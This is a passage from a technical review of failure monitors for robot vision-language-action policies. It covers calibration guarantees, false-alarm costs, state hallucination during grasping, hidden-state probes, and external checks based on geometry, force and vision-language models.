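| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, where no guarantee applies, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of certified runs. The method declined to certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the targets. That range partly reflects how Podolinsky and colleagues chose the table's rows. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half the runs. For a false-alarm target of 10%, no early-detection target met this condition.

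The two kinds of conformal calibration did much worse at these six false-alarm targets, meeting them in 0 to 29% of runs on unseen tasks. Even on familiar tasks, the simple version met its target in only 57 to 71% of runs. The misses on familiar tasks are consistent with the mathematics, because conformal prediction guarantees the target rate only on average over many calibration sets. At a target of 20%, its average rate on familiar tasks was 19.2%. But an engineer has only one calibration set, which can easily give too high a rate. Learn-then-Test leaves a margin to protect against an unlucky set.

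Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from that margin. With a 20% target, it gave 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% early detections on those tasks. Simple conformal calibration with a 10% target gave 15.6% and 35.3%, although these averages cover all 14 runs, while the Learn-then-Test averages cover only the seven certified runs. An engineer could get similar behavior by setting a lower target for conformal calibration. Learn-then-Test also gives a warning, before the robot is in use, if the monitor can't support the requested rates.

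It also needs more data than a small laboratory usually has. The LIBERO-X runs each had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. The real-robot runs had only 12 to 14 successes, too few to certify any useful pair of targets in at least half of the runs. VLA-TuG therefore has no such guarantee on real hardware.

### How often an alarm is right

How likely an alarm is to be right depends not only on the two error rates but also on how often the policy fails. With *π* as the share of rollouts that fail, Bayes' rule gives

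P(failure | alarm) ≥ *πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

The expression is a lower bound because *β* is the minimum allowed early-detection rate and *α* the maximum allowed false-alarm rate, and because late alarms on failed rollouts are also correct.

As the policy improves, an alarm becomes less likely to be right, even if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose the early-detection rate is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2. If 20 of 100 rollouts fail, the monitor catches 10 of them early and wrongly stops 16 of the 80 successes, so an alarm is right at least 38% of the time (10 of 26). If 50 fail, it catches 25 early and wrongly stops 10, and this minimum rises to 71%. If only 5 fail, it drops to 12%.

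For VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, the bound was between 58 and 71%, but more than half of the rollouts there failed. When *α* and *β* are equal, they cancel out of the formula and the bound is *π*. This happens in the table's first row, where both targets are 15% and the bound is 58%. In that row, the guarantee by itself adds nothing beyond the fact that most rollouts fail, although the alarms were right about 92% of the time on familiar tasks. The bound also needs a good estimate of *π*, and the failure rate on new skills sometimes differed a lot from the rate in the calibration data.

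### Whether the rollout can still succeed

Even a correct alarm is useful only if there is an intervention worth making. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues tested this in *RESCUE* (October 2026). They saved the states of the simulator and the policy at the boundary of every action chunk, then restored each saved state and compared what happened with and without an intervention. The data cover 1,562 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 restarts from the saved states.

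The intervention is a fixed script. The robot freezes for 8 steps, then lowers and opens its gripper if the last gripper command was positive. It then pulls back and waits before the policy takes over again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call a saved state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from that state is at least one half.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of these rollouts had a recoverable state when the policy continued from a saved state, while 33 did with the script, and 32 had none either way. Without the script, the median last recoverable moment was step 44 of 220. In rollouts where these events occurred, this was about 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp and 34 steps before the robot dropped an object. A monitor that raises its alarm only after a drop would usually be too late.

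The script is not always better than doing nothing. For π0.5, the script and doing nothing each gave a recoverable state in 25 of 55 failures. On versions of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened with random movements, the script gave a recoverable state less often than doing nothing did, in 43 rather than 50 of 51 failures in one test and in 41 rather than 51 of 87 in another. Rogers and colleagues report that they can predict failure before OpenVLA reaches an estimated unrecoverable state, but the value of that prediction depends on what the robot could do at that moment.

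### The price of a false alarm

A simpler response is to stop the robot, reset the scene and try again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful rollout takes. A failed rollout that nobody stops runs to the time limit and then needs a reset anyway, so an alarm saves only the remaining time.

One monitor in the test counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved. On OpenVLA-OFT, it caught 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each catch therefore saved 87 steps on average, which take as long as 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes as much time as about 1.24 resets, which is the time for the reset and a new attempt minus the time the interrupted rollout would still have needed. The monitor has to catch about 14 failures to make up for the time lost to one false alarm.

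In this test, 13.7% of rollouts failed. Per 1,000 rollouts, the monitor would catch about 121 failures, saving the equivalent of 10.8 resets. It would also stop about 63 successful rollouts, a false-positive rate of 7.25%, and lose the equivalent of 78 resets. To break even, it would need a false-positive rate of 1.01%. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would need a rate of about 3% or lower to break even.

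A monitor modeled on SAFE, which read the policy's hidden states, did worse. Its threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms, but on held-out tasks it stopped 26.5% of the runs that would have succeeded, adding about half a reset to the cost of each completed task. None of the monitors was shown to cost less than never intervening, on either OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5 in LIBERO-Plus. With thresholds chosen to minimize cost, five of eight configurations never raised an alarm on the test data. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset reduced the monitors' cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but they were still not clearly worthwhile.

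The result depends on the policy. The SAFE-style monitor did save a little time on a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a failure wastes only time. If catching each failure also prevented damage worth a little over half a reset, the stalled-hand monitor in the example above would break even. All the failures in the simulation were timeouts, so we can't tell from the data how often a robot breaks something or whether an alarm at step 133 would come soon enough to prevent it.

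### Recovering after a correct alarm

A more capable intervention might change the balance. Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which VLA-TuG's alarm pauses the policy, another program nudges the arm, and the policy then succeeds. In one, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom but grasped it after the wrist camera was moved toward it. The researchers didn't measure how often such corrections help.

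*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soddy and colleagues (2026) predicted the failures of a policy called MemoryVLA early, but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success.

Shen and colleagues' own system, RoboHarness-Zero, had more success with an external monitor. A large vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra, watches the camera images while a policy controls the robot. If progress stalls or the robot goes for the wrong object, the model first rewrites the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, it may briefly move the arm itself before returning control to the policy. On 200 simulated kitchen scenes, the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 policy succeeded in 115 on its own and in 141 with this supervision. A control condition that only repeated the original instruction at regular intervals succeeded in 113, so the gain did not come from repetition.

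Recovery remained the bottleneck. The supervising model had intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that failed both with and without supervision. In a separate check of 35 failed skill attempts supervised by a different model, 11 recovered after the intervention, 22 did not, and two were unclear. Recovery failed when the corrective grasp missed or the policy couldn't find the object after regaining control. In three scenes that the policy had solved alone, the supervisor's tool missed a grasp and then kept the gripper closed, which prevented another attempt.

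Supervision pays off only if it rescues more rollouts than it spoils. With *b* as the policy's own success rate, *r* as the share of its successes that survive supervision and *s* as the share of its failures that supervision rescues, the condition is

*b*(1 − *r*) ≤ (1 − *b*)*s*

In the kitchen scenes, 104 of 115 successful runs still succeeded, and 37 of 85 failed runs became successes. If the same share of failures were corrected, a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time would need to keep about 98% of its successes to avoid lowering its overall success rate.

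## Failures that the policy's own hidden states hide

A probe on hidden states can recover only what the policy has represented, and that representation may be wrong. If the hidden states after an empty grasp are much the same as after a good one, the monitor raises no alarm while the arm moves to the plate without the object. A supervising model that watches the camera images does not rely on the policy's representation. The main objection to internal monitors is that they can miss such failures. How much this matters depends on how often policies act on a false state, and on whether their hidden states at that moment really match those of a success.

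### Acting on a grasp that never happened

Lee and colleagues call this pattern state hallucination. The policy keeps generating movements based on a robot-object state that the robot has not achieved. It takes three forms, which follow the stages of a pick-and-place task:

- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target object.
- In a transport hallucination, the gripper stays closed after a failed grasp and travels toward the destination without the object.
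- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

If the gripper touches the bowl and slips off, the policy only misjudged the position, so this is not a grasp hallucination. If the arm then continues to the plate, that is a transport hallucination.

Lee and colleagues counted these events in rollouts of two policies. The OpenVLA rollouts covered three LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed lighting and backgrounds, and the π0.5 rollouts covered six tasks from RoboCasa, a simulator of home kitchens.

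| Share of rollouts with | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Grasp hallucination | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| Transport hallucination | 38.0% | 7.6% |
| Place hallucination | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Hallucination and failure | 60.0% | 37.1% |
| Success | 26.0% | 41.9% |
| Success without hallucination | 16.0% | 39.0% |

These conditions are hard for both policies, so the rates would be lower in familiar scenes. But hallucination occurred in most of the failed rollouts, about 81% of them for OpenVLA and about 64% for π0.5.

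After the gripper closed on air, OpenVLA continued toward the destination in more than half of the affected rollouts, and π0.5 did so in about a fifth. This may be because π0.5 receives joint readings, which can include how far the gripper has closed, while OpenVLA has only the camera image. The benchmarks also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

Some rollouts succeed even after a hallucination. A monitor that raised an alarm at every hallucination would have stopped 10 of every 26 successful OpenVLA rollouts, a false-positive rate of 38%. For π0.5, the rate would be about 7%. An empty grasp is therefore a bad time to stop OpenVLA, even if the monitor detects it perfectly.

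### Traces of the mistake

However, a hallucinating policy may have different hidden states from a succeeding one. Lee and colleagues looked for differences in two places.

Attention weights determine how much each position in the network draws on the others. Just before a successful grasp, the positions that produce the movement drew mainly on the image patches showing the gripper and the target object. In hallucinated rollouts, they drew less on those patches and more on the background. Lee and colleagues show this on example rollouts and do not report how well attention would separate successful rollouts from hallucinated ones.

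The other was a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, 100 of them active at a time, which they trained on the image patches. Using outlines of the objects, they averaged each feature's activation over a region such as the gripper or the target, and took its highest value in each rollout. They then scored each pair of a feature and a region by

*s* = *m*(hallucinated failures) − ½ · [*m*(clean successes) + *m*(other failures)]

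where *m* is the average of those highest values over a group of rollouts. If a feature averages 0.9 in hallucinated failures, 0.1 in clean successes and 0.3 in other failures, its score is 0.7.

The high-scoring features stayed weak in clean successes and became strong around the moment of the hallucination, across different tasks and scenes. Failed rollouts are longer, which could produce a positive score by itself, and subtracting only half of the other failures' average does not fully correct for that. But length does not easily explain why a feature would rise at the empty grasp. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many hallucinations the features would detect in new rollouts, or at what false-positive rate.

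They used the features to repair the policies instead, fine-tuning each policy to weaken five feature-region pairs linked to hallucination and strengthen five linked to success. Averaged over the two policies, the share of rollouts with a hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and the share of clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. This suggests that the features are involved in the behavior. Fine-tuning toward randomly chosen features would have been a useful comparison, but they did not report one.

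Choosing features by their average over the whole image reduced hallucinations only to 45.8%. The signal of an empty grasp seems to be in a few patches, so a monitor that averages all tokens into one vector, as the Progress Probe does, could miss it.

### The missing test of a "grasped" probe

A probe for grasped(bowl_1) can miss a failed grasp even when the hidden state contains a trace of the failure. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 when the gripper is closed, and the second is 1 when it has closed on nothing. After a good grasp the hidden state is (1, 0), and after an empty one it is (1, 1). If the training rollouts contain no empty grasps, the second number is always 0, so training never changes the probe's weight on it, which starts out close to zero. The probe then outputs "grasped" in both cases. A detector trained on failures could identify the empty grasp from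 the second number.

No published study appears to have measured what a "grasped" probe outputs while a robot continues its task with an empty gripper. The closest evidence is mixed. The contact probe on MolmoBot still responded when researchers moved the object out of a closed grip, which is encouraging. But on a real arm, features labeled as holding a lid fired briefly in rollouts where the robot had failed to grasp it.

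*VREgo* (2026) tested another kind of policy, trained on demonstrations that people recorded with virtual-reality headsets. In one episode, the researchers repeated each of the policy's 155 computations with altered inputs. Flipping the input that records whether the hand is closed flipped the first predicted grip command in 146 of them. Redrawing the gripper in the image, or blanking the image, changed nothing. The policy here based its grip commands on its current grip and ignored the camera. In a network that works this way, a probe would most easily detect that the hand is closed, whether or not it is holding anything. However, the test covered only one episode and did not examine hidden states.

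The missing experiment would take little work, since LIBERO's simulator can label both the atom and the hallucination. Someone could apply the probes of Lu and colleagues to rollouts in which the gripper travels empty and measure the share of frames where the probes output true for grasped(bowl_1). A low share would largely answer the objection for OpenVLA, while a high share would mean that the effect check fails in the very rollouts where it is needed.

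### The wrong object, on schedule

A policy can also represent the scene correctly and still do the wrong task. π0.5 kept reaching for the original fruit when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction to name another one. When they instead kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, the robot grasped the named fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and reached for the fruit's old position in the rest.

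π0.5 followed the instruction in at least 3 of the 18 episodes. The count may be too low because a robot that reached the right fruit but failed to grip it was also scored as wrong. With so few episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 41%. This result agrees with those for π0.5 in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the policy bases its movements on a memorized layout.

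Such a rollout looks like a success to a monitor that doesn't use the instruction, because the arm moves as it did in the demonstrations and stays on schedule. To raise an alarm, a monitor has to compare the instruction with the object in the gripper, as the probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained on swapped nouns in effect does.

The probes that Lu and colleagues trained may not be able to tell the two bowls apart, even though the atom grasped(bowl_1) names a specific one. The goal is the same in all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, and the training data contain only successes, so whenever the gripper held a bowl, it was almost always bowl_1. The atom grasped(bowl_2) would have been true so rarely that their 1% filter would have removed it. Training therefore did not push the probe for grasped(bowl_1) to distinguish the bowls, and the probe could well output true when the robot is carrying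 the wrong one. To teach the difference, the training data would need rollouts in which the robot holds the other bowl.

### What a predicate check would catch

*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives some idea of which failures are common. Running out of time was the most frequent unsuccessful outcome for every policy it tested, happening in 64 to 89% of episodes. Objects fell outside the workspace in 3.5 to 5.7% of operations. Safety stops ended 12.2% of SmolVLA's episodes and none of another policy's. A timeout only describes how an attempt ended, though, and many timeouts could have begun with a missed grasp.

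The table lists the main types of failure. The entries in the middle column apply to a monitor that uses the atoms of Lu and colleagues and the four checks on contradictions, preconditions, effects and deadlines.

| Failure | What an internal predicate check would show | Evidence from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | The effect check fails, unless the probe has learned "gripper closed" | Sparse features rise around empty grasps, but nobody has tested a "grasped" probe |
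| Drop | grasped(bowl_1) turns false before the bowl reaches the plate | Hidden states moved toward those of failed rollouts when a pot fell, in one example |
| Stall | Every atom is plausible, and only the deadline passes | Good in simulation, where progress probes detect stalled rollouts |
| Wrong object | The effect check fails if the probe tells the objects apart | An ordinary progress probe misses it, and one retrained on swapped nouns reacts |
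| Wrong place | on(bowl_1, plate_1) never turns true | No test on misplaced objects |
| Spill | Nothing, since no atom describes the contents | A progress probe did worse than guessing on coffee beans |
| Slip or excess force | Nothing until the object leaves the gripper | Limited evidence on contact, none on force |
| Event outside the list | Nothing | A general failure score might react, but there are no results by type |

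The evidence on drops is a single illustrated rollout in *SAFE*, which does not establish a detection rate. Stalls are the most favorable case for detection because the scene stops changing as time passes, but a policy can stall even when each of its plans looks reasonable. One of the *VREgo* policies set a cube down in 67 episodes but opened the gripper by itself in only 9. In the episode that the researchers examined, 144 of 155 plans contained the release, always at the 48th of 50 steps. The robot executed only the beginning of each plan before computing another, so it never released the cube.

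Misplaced objects are hard to detect for a different reason. An atom is either true or false, so a bowl balanced on the rim of the plate may count as on it. A monitor could use a stricter predicate, but the hidden states would then have to encode the bowl's position to within a centimeter or so. The position probes on MolmoBot suggest that this precision is hard to achieve.

Force is a more basic limit, because OpenVLA's only inputs are an image and a sentence. If the gripper presses too hard on a paper cup, nothing in the input changes until the cup visibly bends, and a probe can't recover information that never entered the network. π0.5's joint readings might give an indirect hint, because an arm that pushes against something stops moving. Adding probes or features won't help, so either the robot or the monitor needs another sensor.

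The list of atoms can leave out any number of events. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of two-armed robots into types that include a tipped object, a target area that another object already occupies, and an early mistake that remains in the scene and spoils a later step. Someone can add an atom for each of these, but only after thinking of the failure.

### Checks on the gripper and on 3D points

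The cheapest external check asks whether anything is in the gripper. *FoRe* (2026) does it with a force sensor. A held object keeps the measured force at a steady level above zero during transport, so the controller reports a failed grasp when

the gripper has the command to close, and the force is at or below a small threshold

It then switches to a separate policy that has learned to retry. This kind of check doesn't depend on what the main policy represents, so it detects when the gripper moves toward the plate empty. Like the gripper rule in *NS-VLA*, it misses cases where the robot picks up the wrong bowl.

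A closed gripper can also touch an object without holding it. *AGM* (2026) therefore uses the gripper's opening width only to find moments when a grasp may have happened. It confirms the grasp by tracking the object in the video and checking that the object rises with the gripper. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026) also confirms grasps, using a small test lift. After an empty grasp, its robot tries once more and then asks the person for clarification.

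*CARE* computes predicates from geometry. At moments such as the closing of the gripper, one vision model outlines the gripper, the object and the target in the camera images, and another estimates depth. Together they give a cloud of 3D points for each item. The robot has to grasp again if

‖*p*_grip − *p*_object‖ > *δ*, or *n*₁ · *n*₂ ≥ 0, or *w* ≤ *ε*

The first condition means that the object's center is too far from the grip's center. In the second, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the directions the object's surface faces at the two contact points. In a firm grip they point away from each other, so the product is negative. The third means that the fingers, whose opening is *w*, have closed almost completely.

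Across three simulated and two real tasks, these checks agreed with human labels in 93.8% of cases and took 0.24 seconds each. Given the same observations, the vision-language model GPT-4.1 agreed in 71.4% of cases and took 3.40 seconds. Current models are much better than GPT-4.1, so the accuracy gap may have shrunk. The monitor is less reliable over a whole task than on a single check. If a task needs five checks and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 73% (0.938⁵).

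The monitor needs a graphics card for its two vision models and a person to define the geometric conditions for every new skill. Its benefit depends on what the robot can do after an alarm. On five simulated tasks, the π0 policy succeeded in 31.6% of attempts. Adding the monitor and its corrective instructions raised this to 35.8%, training on corrective demonstrations without the monitor raised it to 40.8%, and doing both raised it to 54.8%.

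### Relations between objects

*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) tries to learn geometric conditions from a dozen successful demonstrations per task, so that nobody has to write them. For each pair of relevant items, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl, the monitor encodes the pair's 3D points as a vector. A separate detector for each pair scores how unusual the vector is for the current stage of the task. An unusual pair triggers an alarm only if the pair matters at that stage. A vision-language model judges each pair's importance beforehand, from the demonstrations, so no large model has to run alongside the robot.

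Schneider and colleagues tested it on 178 attempts by a real arm, 135 of them failures:

| Task | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a bowl | 33.3% | 0% |
| Set a fallen cup upright | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Pour a ball from a cup into a bowl | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | 58.5% | 11.6% |

The monitor's balanced accuracy was 73.4%. The best competing method, which measures how much a policy's sampled movements differ, reached 65.2%. Judging which pairs matter at each stage was essential. When every pair counted at every stage, the monitor caught 85.9% of the failures but also stopped 69.8% of the successful runs.

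The monitor did best on pouring, which used a ball, whereas the Progress Probe did worse than guessing on coffee beans. A ball is much easier to follow than a bean, so the comparison is only weak evidence about spills in general. The monitor partly explains its alarms by reporting which pair looked wrong. For correctly detected failures, the reported pair matched a human annotator's choice in 93.3% of cases when the task was putting the object in the bowl, and in 68 to 69% for the other tasks.

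Schneider and colleagues list failures that their monitor can miss: small position errors, objects that were not in the demonstrations, forces that don't show in the geometry, and any breakdown in tracking. Another weakness is that the monitor depends on the policy it checks. It doesn't read the policy's hidden states, but it gets the current stage and the importance of each pair from two extra policy outputs. If the policy is wrong about the stage, it can stop the monitor from checking the pair that has gone wrong. For example, the monitor might miss an empty gripper on its way to the bowl, because the pair of gripper and object could already have lost its importance.

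### Models that watch the video

A general vision-language model needs no list of objects. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a system that combines such a model with a check on the policy's movements. The paper divides failures into erratic ones, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, and failures of progress, in which it steadily does something that doesn't solve the task. State hallucination mostly causes failures of progress.

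Sentinel detects erratic failures by sampling many plans at each step and comparing their distribution with that of the previous step's plans, over the stretch of time both cover. It adds up the differences over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. To detect failures of progress, it gives a model such as GPT-4o the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing.

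On simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed in a steady way, the check on plans alone caught 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false-positive rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o needed the video, because with only a single image it reported a failure in every rollout, including the successes. On a real robot pushing a chair, the two detectors together caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

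GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is making no progress can usually wait. A robot moving to a plate without holding anything can also wait, but one about to drop a glass needs a faster response. Park and colleagues add that models like GPT-4o tend to detect a failure only once it is fully visible.

A smaller, specialized model removes most of the delay. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model with four billion parameters on 25 hours of robot recordings to predict what the cameras will show next. It then fine-tunes the model on 52 or 100 labeled episodes to output the current phase, whether something has failed, and whether the task is complete. At runtime, the model receives only the instruction and the camera images and takes about 0.2 seconds per reading.

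In 40 real trials of packing reels into a box, *RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12, and all 11 recoveries succeeded. It triggered no false recoveries in either test. This is the best record of any monitor discussed here, but the evidence on false alarms is limited. At least 22 of the real trials had no failure, and with zero false alarms in 22 trials, the true rate could still be more than 10%. The monitor had also trained on labeled episodes of the same tasks. On a harder set of recordings, its average precision for failures was only 46% with 52 labeled episodes and 72% with 100. Recognizing phases took fewer labels, with 52 episodes giving 93% accuracy.

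### Checks on the movements alone

Some monitors use neither hidden states nor images. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, measured only the commands that a policy sends to the motors, which takes 13 millionths of a second per step. The test covered three small policies in simulation. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block onto a target, and ACT passed a cube between two arms. These are the AUROCs for predicting failure:

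| Measure over the episode | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often movements reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Share of stalled steps | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Reversals were a good sign of a policy that dithers. Speed limits, which Gupta describes as the most common safety check in code for running VLAs, predicted almost nothing. Stalls also predicted almost nothing, although a simple stall counter caught most of OpenVLA-OFT's failures in *RESCUE*. Gupta notes that pushing a block may rarely produce stalls. Each measure covers a whole episode, so the figures don't show how early an alarm would come. The test included neither OpenVLA nor π0.

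Gupta points out that the method can't detect a smooth movement toward the wrong target. Whether a movement is right also depends on the scene and the instruction, so a check on movements alone is little help when the robot moves smoothly to the wrong bowl, or to the plate with an empty gripper.

### Using the disagreement

An internal and an external reading of the same atom might be worth more together than either alone. This is a proposal, and no study seems to have tested it for VLAs. For the atom grasped(bowl_1), the combinations could mean the following:

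| Probe on hidden states | External check | Likely situation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | The grasp worked | Continue |
| Not held | Not held | The grasp failed and the policy represents this | Wait for a retry |
| Held | Not held | State hallucination | Stop or intervene |
| Not held | Held | One reading is wrong, or the policy may release the bowl | Check again |

If the external check is reliable, it can detect the empty gripper without the probe. The probe would add a guess at what the robot will do next. If the probe could tell whether the robot is about to retry the grasp or move to the plate, the monitor could let rollouts that would recover from an empty grasp continue.

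The share of disagreements that reflect real hallucinations depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose the monitor makes one comparison per rollout, the external check is right 93.8% of the time, as in *CARE*, and the probe errs in 2% of ordinary cases but always outputs "held" during a transport hallucination. Errors alone then produce a disagreement in about 8% of rollouts without a transport hallucination. If 38% of rollouts have transport hallucinations, as with OpenVLA, about 88% of the disagreements would be real. At π0.5's rate of 7.6%, only about half would be. Using a force sensor for the external check would help, partly because it doesn't rely on the policy's cameras. A hand that blocks the view could mislead the probe and a camera-based check at once.

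The scheme also assumes that the policy acts on what the probe reads. This is far from certain, since π0.5 ignored a swapped noun even though a probe could recover it from the hidden states. The assumption is easy to check on recorded rollouts by comparing how often the robot retries after an empty grasp when the probe reads "not held" and when it reads "held". If the two rates are the same, the probe adds nothing beyond the force sensor.
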